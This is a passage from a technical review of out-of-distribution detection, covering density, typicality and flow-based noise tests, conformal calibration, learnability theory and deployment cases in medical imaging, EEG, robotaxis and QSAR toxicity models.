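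They also prove that a density score has the best possible AUROC if outliers are uniformly distributed in the chosen space, which extends the earlier argument for thresholds. They speculate that some transformation can always make the outliers uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's formula implies that such a transformation must stretch space in proportion to q(x), the density of the outliers, and the density of familiar inputs then becomes p(x)/q(x). Finding this transformation therefore requires knowing the density of the outliers.

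### Looking for structure in the noise

The input with 1,024 features equal to 1 passed the typicality tests because they checked only one number. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes a detector that checks two statistics. It trains a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually turns noise into images, and runs it in reverse. This should turn a familiar 32 by 32 image into 3,072 independent draws from N(0,1). One statistic measures how closely the values follow a normal distribution, and the other measures repeating patterns among them. The detector compares each statistic with its values on held-out familiar images and uses the more extreme result.

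| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Density | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

These AUROCs are for single images, and the improvement over typicality is large. The flow evidently retains information about novelty that its density doesn't reflect. But an AUROC of 0.671 is weak for telling faces from animals and vehicles. The test also flags some genuine CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn the background into proper noise.

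The theory supports the test less strongly than the results do. A perfect flow turns the familiar distribution as a whole into Gaussian noise and a different distribution into something else, but this doesn't guarantee that each unfamiliar image becomes unusual noise. By Le Lan and Dinh's third result, another flow with exactly the same image density could send a particular image of a house number to an ordinary point and a particular image of an animal to an unusual one. The test works because of the flows that training tends to find. This is an empirical tendency that could change with the architecture.

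### What a domain needs in many dimensions

A domain-based classifier needs examples in every direction to find a boundary. Suppose the domain is a ball, and every object in it should lie within half the ball's radius of some example. A ball of half the radius has 2^-d of the volume in d dimensions, so covering the domain takes at least 2^d examples. That is about a million examples for 20 features and about 10^308 for 1,024.

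Simpler shapes require fewer examples but cause other errors. Suppose each of ten features can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The smallest ball that contains this domain has 249 times the domain's volume, compared with 1.6 times for two features, so it accepts far more uniformly distributed outliers. A box fits the domain exactly, but its edges come from the most extreme examples. With 10,000 examples, a new member falls outside the observed range of a given feature only 0.02% of the time, but with 1,024 independent features, it falls outside at least one range about 19% of the time. The designer can widen the box, but has to decide by how much without any examples beyond the edge.

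A density model can avoid some of the difficulty of high dimensions by using averages. If the features are independent and normal, 10,000 examples are enough to estimate all 1,024 means and variances accurately, even though most directions contain no examples. Duin and Pekalska chose not to use averages, a disadvantage that grows with the number of features. However, the density model relies on an assumed distribution shape, which may be wrong.

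Distances also become less informative. With 10,000 examples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, a new sample is typically about 0.02 from its nearest example and about 5 from its furthest. In 1,024 dimensions, the two distances are about 42 and 48. The nearest example is hardly nearer than the rest, and a modest amount of noise can change which example is nearest.

This affects the union of balls too, because each ball now has a radius of at least 42. The empty centre is only about 32 from each example, so it lies inside thousands of balls. A nearest-neighbour score would rank it as more familiar than any genuine new sample.

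These figures apply to features that vary independently, but real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If a class has ten underlying parameters, the number of examples needed to learn it depends mainly on those ten. This helps density models too. Nearest neighbours works well on network features, which suggests that the features have already removed much of the irrelevant variation. However, they may also remove the difference that matters, as with the dogs and cats.

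### Separating the explanations

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled method, not just a repair for densities. On this view, much of the dispute should be about q(x), the density of unfamiliar inputs, and a bad guess at q can do more harm than no guess. Bomatter and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts the size of the compressed image file, which amounts to using a file compressor as q. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782. For a model trained on faces, it lowered the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077 on house numbers and from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10.

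To find out how much of the failure is model error, researchers need a source of images whose density they know exactly, such as a trained flow. They could draw a large training set from the flow and fit a second model to those images. If the first flow's exact density is higher for house numbers than for its own samples, model error can't be the whole explanation. If only the second model's density is higher for house numbers, the failure comes from model error, which a better architecture or more data might fix.

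The same setup can test the argument about coordinates. Researchers would apply an invertible brightness curve to all the images, refit every detector and count how many accept-or-reject decisions change. The exact ratio of two known densities should give the same decisions. Decisions from the density threshold and the union of balls may both change, and the counts would show which method depends more on the coordinates.

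A test of domain-based classifiers must vary the number of features and examples while keeping the true domain known, and measure how often each rule rejects new members of the class and how often it accepts inputs from the empty interior or from outside. If domain rules need exponentially more examples as features are added, even when the class has only a few underlying parameters, then ignoring frequencies requires too many examples in high dimensions. If the number of examples needed grows only with the number of underlying parameters, the case for domain rules depends on finding a representation that exposes those parameters.

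## What can be guaranteed about inputs never sampled

Examples of the known classes let us estimate a test's false rejection rate but not its false acceptance rate. Tax admits that without example outliers, nobody can check the assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed.

More data from the familiar class wouldn't help. Even if we knew that the class follows N(0,1), we couldn't tell how many novel inputs the earlier interval from −1.96 to 1.96 would accept. It accepts almost none if they follow N(20,1) and almost all if they follow N(0,0.25), and nothing about the familiar class favours either possibility. A rule can limit false acceptance for every distribution of novel inputs only by accepting almost nothing.

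Choosing a better score doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* builds on a proof by Zhang and colleagues that, for almost any single score, some novel distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one. In the earlier example with 1,024 features, the test of distance from the centre accepted an input whose features all equalled 1. If a source produced only inputs whose features all equalled one another, at the same distances from the centre as familiar inputs, the test would reject them no more often than it rejects familiar inputs.

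### Controlling false rejection without a density

False rejection is much easier to control. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any method that scores how strange an input looks. They train it on one part of the familiar data and keep n other familiar inputs for calibration. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as strange as x) / (n + 1).

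With 999 calibration inputs, p(x) is at most 0.01 when no more than 9 of them are at least as strange as x. Rejecting x in that case gives an average false rejection rate of at most 1%. This is because a familiar x is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked by strangeness with the calibration inputs, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten strangest and being rejected. Ties can only lower this rate.

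The argument holds whether the score is a density, the distance to the centre of a ball, a network's softmax probability, or anything else. Bomatter and colleagues point out that a poor model of the familiar data should make their detector miss more novel inputs, but doesn't raise its false rejection rate. Even a score that is just a random number rejects 1% of familiar inputs and 1% of novel ones, so the guarantee doesn't show that a detector can tell the two apart.

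The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a deployer normally has only one. For a single set of 999 inputs, the actual rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3%. It has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. The relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

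Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that adjusts the p-values so they are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Rejecting an input then requires stronger evidence, so the test misses more novel inputs.

Testing a whole batch takes more care, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can test whether a batch contains any outliers. But if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the p-values in the batch, can still keep the average share of familiar inputs among those it flags below a chosen level, such as 10%. This guarantee doesn't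 limit how many novel inputs the procedure misses, so flagging nothing would also satisfy it.

### When the calibration sample is biased

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, as *ConfHit* (2026) explains. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a calibration sample with the wrong frequencies does not.

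For the machine that ran mostly at low load, suppose 50 of the 999 calibration readings come from high load, and a density score ranks them all as stranger than the rest. A test at the 5% level rejects a reading if at most 49 calibration readings are at least as strange. It therefore accepts a new high-load reading only if that reading is less strange than all 50 high-load calibration readings. This has a 1 in 51 chance of happening, so the test rejects 98% of new high-load readings. While high load makes up 5% of use, the overall false rejection rate is about 4.9%, within the guaranteed 5%. If high load rises to half of use, the rate rises to 49%.

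Two of the earlier repairs also work here: calibrating each load separately, or giving more weight to readings from a load that has become more common. Separate calibration at the 5% level requires at least 19 calibration readings per load, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested thresholds calibrated on training data across 96 settings with images, text and documents. The thresholds were supposed to reject 10% of familiar inputs but rejected 19.4%. Calibrating on held-out familiar inputs from the test data reduced the rate to 10.0%. Correcting the features' averages alone didn't help, because the features had become more variable.

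### When familiar examples are enough

Bounding both errors requires some assumption about the novel inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask which assumptions are enough. They consider a set of possible scenarios, each with one distribution of familiar inputs, one of novel inputs and a share π of novel inputs in use. (They call a scenario a "domain", which is unrelated to a class domain.) A learning algorithm sees n labelled familiar examples and picks a rule from a fixed collection H. The risk of a rule h in scenario D is

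R_D(h) = (1 − π) × (average loss on familiar inputs) + π × (average loss on novel inputs).

OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

average of R_D(chosen rule) − lowest R_D(h) in H ≤ ε(n)

in every scenario, with the same ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows. The average is over training samples. This definition doesn't require a low error rate, only one close to the best that H allows.

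Overlap between familiar and novel inputs can be enough to make OOD detection impossible to learn. For example, let familiar inputs be uniform between 0 and 2 and novel ones uniform between 1 and 3, and let π be the share of inputs that are novel. Between 1 and 2, the best rule accepts if π is below a half and rejects if it is above. The algorithm has to choose without knowing π, and more familiar examples don't help because they look the same whatever π is. If it accepts this region, its error rate is 5% when π is 0.1 but 45% when π is 0.9, where rejecting would have given 5%. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn OOD detection across all scenarios, unless the hypothesis space H is trivial.

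Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, OOD detection is provably unlearnable under three conditions: H has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), for every input H contains a rule that rejects it, and some rule in H accepts infinitely many inputs. For ordinary fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^7398 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels alone. An algorithm could succeed by memorising every familiar image and rejecting everything else, but nobody could collect enough examples.

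The more useful positive results assume a restricted set of scenarios. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the input space is bounded, learning is possible exactly when H meets a "compatibility" condition. For each familiar distribution, H must contain a single rule that is nearly the best both on that distribution and on every novel distribution that might accompany it. This requires the designer to rule out in advance any novelty that looks like the familiar class.

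*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUROC. Similar impossibility results hold there, even though AUROC doesn't depend on π. The paper concludes that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Gaps, smooth densities and convex classes

Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every scenario. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes this definition. It also allows an algorithm that keeps collecting examples until it can stop with a good rule, even if nobody can say beforehand how many it will need. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learning.

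Even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee learning to tell them apart, whatever rules it may use. Suppose first that familiar values fill the interval from 0 to 1 and novel values lie outside it. To do well, the algorithm must eventually accept values between its examples. Now suppose the familiar values are a huge number of points scattered across the interval, and the novel values are other points among them. If there are enough points, the algorithm will again accept values between its examples, including the novel ones. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited capacity would be enough for learning whenever H contains a perfect rule.

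The table lists what further assumptions achieve. "Bounded" means that the distance between any two familiar inputs is below a known limit.

| Assumption | Can the algorithm eventually succeed? | Can we fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the class is bounded |
| No overlap, and a smooth familiar or novel density | Yes | If the class is bounded |
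| No overlap, and a convex class | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
| No overlap, and a convex class with a density | Yes | Not with two or more features, even if the class is bounded |

With a gap, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of an example. Duin and Pekalska use the same union of balls, but set the radius from the spacing of the examples. In the machine example the radius was 1, so false acceptance is impossible only if every fault differs from every healthy reading by more than 1. The faulty reading of 90 increased the radius to 28, which would require a much wider gap.

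A density is smooth here if it can't change faster than a known rate. If the familiar density is smooth, it must fall to zero before it reaches any novel input. If it changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, for example, any input with a density of 0.02 is at least 0.2 away from all novel inputs, so a density threshold can separate such inputs from novel ones. If the novel density is smooth instead, it must be low near every familiar input, so very small balls around the examples contain few novel inputs.

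These results support both older positions, but under different assumptions. A density method works when the familiar density is smooth, and a distance method works when there is a gap or when the novel density is smooth. The first condition excludes classes with sharp edges, because their density drops abruptly. Healthy readings spread evenly between 18 and 22 are one example.

For a convex class, the algorithm accepts only inputs in the convex hull of the examples. It therefore never accepts an input from outside the class, but it can reject almost all inputs from within it. If 99% of a class lies on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at the examples, so the algorithm rejects nearly all new inputs from the edge. Requiring the class to have a density rules this case out, but classes with densities can come arbitrarily close to it,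 so no fixed number of examples is always enough.

Bounding the class makes the number of examples finite but, as we saw earlier, not necessarily small.

### Mixed samples and labelled outliers

Information about the novel inputs can allow stronger guarantees. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) give the example of a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Biologists have a training set that contains only known species and an unlabelled field sample that also contains other species. They may know from experience roughly what share π of the field sample belongs to those other species.

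Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of clean, mixed and novel inputs with a strangeness score of at most t. The mixed sample combines the other two, so

F_m(t) = (1 − π) F₀(t) + π F_a(t), and therefore F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − π) F₀(t)] / π.

Suppose π is 20%, and a threshold accepts 95% of the clean sample and 80% of the mixed one. It must then accept (0.80 − 0.8 × 0.95)/0.2 = 20% of the novel insects. The biologists have estimated the false acceptance rate without identifying any novel insects, and they can lower the threshold until the estimate falls to 5%.

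The method requires a lot of data when novel inputs are rare. For 95% confidence of detecting at least 90% of novel inputs, with the estimate set to 95%, the theorem requires about 7,900 inputs in each sample if π is 50%, 315,000 if it is 10%, and 35 million if it is 1%. These figures are pessimistic. In a test on artificial data with nine features, Liu and colleagues aimed to detect 98% of novel inputs. When π was 1%, they detected 71% with 100 inputs per sample and 93% with 10,000. When π was 10%, they detected 97.5% with 10,000.

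An upper limit on π is enough for the biologists if the detector tends to give novel inputs higher scores. If they put π at 25% in the example, the estimated false acceptance rate is 35% instead of 20%, so they choose a lower threshold than necessary. On six real datasets, overstating π by at most one percentage point raised the false rejection rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. Understating π is more dangerous. If they put it at 15%, the estimate is −5%, which suggests that the test misses no novel inputs.

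The guarantee also assumes that later novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. The proportion of novel inputs can change, but the guarantee doesn't cover a species that first arrives next year. Liu and colleagues add that such guarantees make no sense against an adversary, who can tailor inputs to the detector.

An unlabelled sample is less informative when the share of novel inputs is unknown. Balachandran proves that it can't distinguish a change in the familiar inputs from the arrival of novel ones. Suppose a test may reject 10% of familiar inputs, and 5% of the stream consists of novel inputs that look exactly like the strangest 10% of the familiar ones. This strange region holds 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5% of the stream. But the same stream could consist entirely of familiar inputs that have become more variable, in which case the test may reject only 10%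 of it. A test that keeps to the 10% limit in both cases can therefore catch at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the novel inputs.

Letting the detector label the stream itself can make detection worse. Balachandran tested detectors that store the strangest inputs they receive and treat later inputs as novel if they resemble the stored ones. When novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were familiar. Each familiar input stored by mistake made similar ones look more novel, and the AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates.

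Labelled outliers allow a direct estimate of how often a test accepts novel inputs. If the test rejects all 300 examples from some source of novel inputs, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of inputs from that source. This bound does not apply to other sources, and training on outliers has the same weakness.

### Assumptions a deployer can check

All three positions need one assumption to limit false rejection and another to limit false acceptance.

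| Position | To limit false rejection | To limit false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Class densities | The sample has the same frequencies as later inputs | Novel inputs rarely fall where the familiar density is high |
| Class domains | The sample covers the whole range of each class, and the range doesn't change | Novel inputs stay outside the fitted boundary, for instance because of a gap |
| Trained network | The calibration sample has the same frequencies as later inputs | The network's features and score separate novel inputs from familiar ones |

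A deployer can check the assumptions about false rejection by having people label a random sample of recent inputs. If a threshold should reject 10% of familiar inputs but rejects 19.4%, as in Balachandran's tests, it will reject about 58 of 300 familiar inputs instead of 30, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

For a domain, a low overall rate of readings outside the boundary can hide a much higher rate in a rare condition. If all 999 held-out readings fall inside the boundary, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such readings fall outside. But if only 5% of readings come from high load, up to 6% of those could fall outside. An engineer who expects more high-load running should collect more readings there and check them separately.

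The assumptions about false acceptance are harder to check, because examples can refute them but seldom confirm them. If healthy readings reach 22, a single fault at 22.5 would disprove the assumption that there is a gap of 1 above them, but a thousand faults near 90 wouldn't prove it. Nor can any finite sample establish how fast a density might change between the examples. Engineers sometimes know from physics that a gap exists, for instance if the smallest crack that matters raises a machine's vibration by a known amount. Bounds on the inputs are easier to confirm, since sensors and pixels have fixed ranges, but they don't help without a gap or a smooth density.

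A deployer can also inspect a random sample of the inputs the system accepts over some period. If people can recognise novel inputs and find none among 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the inputs accepted in that period were novel. This bound requires no assumption about densities, domains or features. However, it applies only to that period, and the system may have done well only because few novel inputs arrived.

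## When rejection makes a deployed system safer

A classifier that can't reject inputs gives a familiar label even to unfamiliar faults, diseases or objects, and the people or software using that label have no sign that it is a guess. In radiotherapy, for example, one program outlines organs on a scan and another uses the outlines to plan treatment. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* warns that artefacts, unusual anatomy or a different scanner can make such outputs unreliable, which raises the risk of clinical errors if nobody notices. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that a program forced to give an opinion on an unknown kind of lesion may get it wrong. It adds that flagging a finding without resolving it can also leave the patient unsafe, so rejection helps only if somebody deals with the rejected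 case.

An Indian health centre had this problem when it used AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software was supposed to reject photographs that were too poor to judge. According to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software accepted 46 of them. Cataracts affected 21 of the 50 eyes, and the software rejected none of these. Rejecting the photographs of these eyes would have given staff a reason to examine them more closely.

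### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, and its novelty test rejects 95% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. The test then rejects 95 novel inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of the rejected inputs are novel. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, that share would fall below 2%, although the test's AUROC would be the same.

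The alarms are worthwhile if they prevent more loss than they cause. Let L be the loss from treating a novel input as familiar, and r the loss from handling one rejection, such as ten minutes of a technician's time. Leaving aside ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, the total loss is 100L without the test and 5L + 590r with it. The test therefore reduces the total loss if L is more than about 6.2 times r. With only 10 novel inputs, L would have to be more than about 54 times r.

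The threshold also depends on r and L. Accepting an input x has an expected loss of P(novel|x) L, so rejecting it has a lower expected loss when P(novel|x) is above r/L. In practice an engineer rarely knows this probability, but may be able to measure a few operating points. The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold to the example with 100 novel inputs. The last column shows how many more alarms the system raises for each additional novel input it catches, compared with the row above (or with no test, for the first row).

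| Novel inputs caught | Familiar inputs rejected | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Extra alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 179 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 16% | 27 |
| 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 372 |

If L is 10 times r, the first threshold is best, followed by the second and then no test. The second is the best of the three when L is between 27 and 372 times r. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise recommend setting thresholds from a measured trade-off curve when a model's probabilities are only estimates, because Chow's rule assumes they are exact. For novelty rejection, measuring the curve also requires examples of novel inputs.

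The calculation also assumes that the fallback always works. If reviewers recognise only half of the novel inputs they receive, the second threshold is better than no test only if L is more than 12 times r. Reviewers may also mislabel familiar inputs. If a hurried reviewer mislabels 10% of these and the classifier would have mislabelled 5%, the 495 false alarms add about 25 mistakes. Reviewers who see five false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss every alarm.

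### Brain recordings with simulated faults

Most studies of OOD detection report only how well a detector separates two sets of inputs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) also measure how rejection changes the accuracy of the remaining answers. They trained a network to classify two-second segments of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings as normal or abnormal. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the recordings came from a hospital collection with more than 2,300 participants.

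Bomatter and Gouk simulated the shifts by altering real recordings. They changed the sampling rate, swapped electrodes, measured voltages against a different reference point, or filtered out some frequencies. Because they had the original of each altered segment, they could measure exactly how much a change affected the classifier.

When a network designed for 100 measurements per second received 200, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.383 at detecting the change, worse than guessing. The noise test described earlier, which checks whether a flow turns an input into ordinary Gaussian noise, had an AUROC of 0.989 for the same change. It was much weaker on subtle changes, with an AUROC of 0.604 when a filter removed only the lowest frequencies.

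Bomatter and Gouk then used both tests to reject inputs. They set the noise test to reject about 1% of familiar segments and the softmax test to reject any segment whose calibrated probability of a correct answer was below 60%. The next table shows their results as outcomes per 100 segments, for an equal mix of normal segments and segments with the wrong sampling rate.

| Rejection rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Rejected | Accuracy when answering |
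|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 | 67.5% |
| Softmax | 61.8 | 27.4 | 10.8 | 69.3% |
| Noise test | 39.9 | 9.6 | 50.5 | 80.7% |
| Both | 36.8 | 6.9 | 56.3 | 84.1% |

The noise test restored accuracy to the 80.5% that the network achieved on unaltered segments, but the system then answered only half the time. The test prevented 23 wrong answers and withheld 28 right ones. The network was right on only about 55% of the altered segments, so many of those right answers were probably luck. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the test is worthwhile when the penalty for a rejection is less than about 0.45.

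At the thresholds Bomatter and Gouk chose, only the noise test protects against the shift, as they conclude. But the softmax test rejected far fewer segments, and each of its rejections prevented slightly more errors on average (0.47, compared with 0.45 for the noise test). A fairer comparison would set both tests to reject the same number of segments.

An equal mix is also unrealistic for most clinics. The noise test rejected 1.5% of unaltered segments in practice, so if 1% of segments had the wrong sampling rate, about 40% of its alarms would be real. These alarms would still be quick to handle if a technician could correct the sampling rate and rerun the recording. If the cause were an unusual patient, there would be no such fix.

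### Shifted inputs that the classifier gets right

Rejecting shifted inputs is much less useful if the classifier still labels most of them correctly. If it labels 90% of foggy photographs correctly, rejecting 100 of them prevents 10 errors but discards 90 correct answers. Rejection is then worthwhile only if it does less than 0.1 times as much harm as an error, compared with 0.45 times for the altered brain recordings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on shifted inputs.

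Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" as meaning "unsafe". They distinguish the training data from the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. In their example, a car built for Europe has a network that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the network may not have learned that sign from the few training images that showed it. The car's designers can exclude China, but they have to make the car handle the rare European sign.

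Hodge and colleagues also complain that most research measures the effect of unfamiliar inputs on one component and ignores how errors spread through the rest of the system. A detection score counts a failure to recognise a stop sign the same as a failure to recognise a sign for a road the car isn't going to take, even though the second error does no harm.

Failure detection instead aims to reject exactly the inputs the classifier would get wrong. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines these to include both inputs from new classes and misclassified inputs from known classes. Ordinary OOD detection is supposed to accept inputs from known classes, even those the classifier gets wrong. Failure detection is closer to what a deployer wants, but *TrustLoRA* notes that covariate shift makes it difficult, partly because shifted members of known classes become hard to tell from new classes.

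### Liver scans from routine care

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested failure detection on a model that a cancer centre had already deployed to outline the liver on CT scans. They took 400 scans from the centre's routine work and 100 from elsewhere, and asked three readers whether each outline would need major editing before clinical use. The outlines for 13 of the centre's scans and 5 of the others needed major editing. Common causes were an enlarged liver, cysts and tumours that had spread, so most failures involved the right organ with an unusual appearance.

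The deployed system already ran five versions of the network, each trained on a different part of the data. The best detector compared the outlines these versions produced, without modeling the scans themselves. It measured how much of the outlines' surfaces lay within 2 mm of each other and flagged scans where that share was low.

| Detector | Failures caught, own scans | False alarms, own scans | Failures caught, other scans | False alarms, other scans |
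|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface agreement | 13 of 13 | about 46 | 5 of 5 | about 22 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 of 13 | about 77 | 2 of 5 | about 46 |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | about 58 | 0 of 5 | about 38 |

With the best detector, a radiologist would have found every serious failure by checking 59 of the centre's 400 scans. Only 22% of the flagged scans had bad outlines, but checking four or five scans to find each one is probably a good use of the radiologist's time. The softmax and energy scores would have caused more work and missed many of the failures.

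Eighteen failures are too few to show that the detector catches nearly all failures. A detector that misses 15% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. An expert also had to grade another 400 scans, 52 of which were failures, to set the threshold, and Bennett and colleagues expect that updating the model may require repeating this. They applied the detectors to past scans, so they didn't measure whether radiologists would have responded correctly to the alarms or whether patients would have benefited.

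Testing on easier inputs can produce a better score that is less useful in practice. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% detection accuracy on 50 brain scans and 50 unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures, which staff are unlikely to submit often. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which the paper acknowledges would be harder.

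### Handing the case to a person

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a Thai clinical programme in which rejections affected patients' care. A network assessed 7,651 patients between 2018 and 2020, and the programme referred 31.5% of them because of eye disease, low visual acuity or ungradable images. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the system did not depend on its own rejections to catch mistakes.

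That network rejected too many images. In *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists agreed with only 387 of 602 referrals. The other 215 could have sent patients on needless journeys and used up specialist appointments. The Indian software had the opposite fault, accepting nearly every ungradable eye. Both systems could reject images, but how useful this was depended on where the threshold was set and who checked the results.

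Even a correct rejection can mislead the person who receives it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI system withheld some of its predictions and notified clinicians when it did. This partly protected the clinicians from following wrong advice, but they missed more conditions and treated fewer of the patients who needed treatment than when they worked without AI.

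One possible explanation is that the clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it meant no such thing. The harmful effect appeared in clinicians who were new to AI but not in those with experience of it, so training might help. The experiment tested clinicians' decisions outside routine patient care, but it identifies a harm that no detection score includes. To measure that harm, researchers have to compare people who receive a rejection with the same people working without AI.

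### When many cars ask for help at once

Calculations like the one with 590 alarms are also based on a steady rate of rejections. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service.

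These requests may not have come from a novelty detector, but any rule that hands unusual cases to people has the same weakness. Suppose 20 operators can each answer one request a minute, and 1,000 cars each ask once an hour. That is about 17 requests a minute, which the operators can manage. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute. After ten minutes 800 are waiting, and a new request will take 40 minutes to reach an operator. A rejection rate that is acceptable on average can therefore be dangerous when one event makes many inputs unfamiliar at once.

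Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. Operators might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This in effect made the situation more familiar, instead of adding people to handle rejections.

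Events in November 2026 involved both kinds of error. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars unable to navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams. Days later, Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* described a recall over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The recalled cars carried on when they should have stopped or followed different instructions. The reports don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the situation or recognised it and chose the wrong action. A better novelty detector would help only in the first case.

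*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety monitors in a simulation where animals cross the road in front of a car. A monitor based on the driving network's uncertainty never triggered, and the car hit the animals. Another monitor, based on rules about safe distances, called for braking, but the software scored the network's original plan higher and followed it, so the car braked too late. *AutoAgent0*'s own system stopped the car and kept it stopped until the animals had crossed.

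In a second encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the distance rules did prevent a collision, but the uncertainty monitor failed again. The two cases show that detecting danger isn't enough if another part of the system can overrule the response. They are illustrations from the developers of the winning system, so they don't measure how often each monitor works.

### The applicability domain of a toxicity model

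Chemists use models called QSARs (quantitative structure-activity relationships) to predict properties such as toxicity from numerical descriptions of a molecule, which might include its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. They have an established practice of defining a model's applicability domain, the set of chemicals for which its predictions should be reliable. An applicability domain resembles a class domain.

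In 2004 the OECD adopted five principles for validating QSAR models, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability". Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company may use a QSAR prediction instead of a test only under certain conditions, one of which is that "the substance falls within the applicability domain". If it doesn't, the company needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test. The rule works well partly because companies have this fallback and nobody has to decide within seconds.

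The OECD's 2007 guidance on validation describes several ways to define the domain, including ranges, geometric regions, distances and probability densities. Only some of these account for how often each kind of chemical occurs in the training set.

| Method | Which chemicals it accepts | Can copies of a training chemical change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Those with every descriptor between its lowest and highest training values | No |
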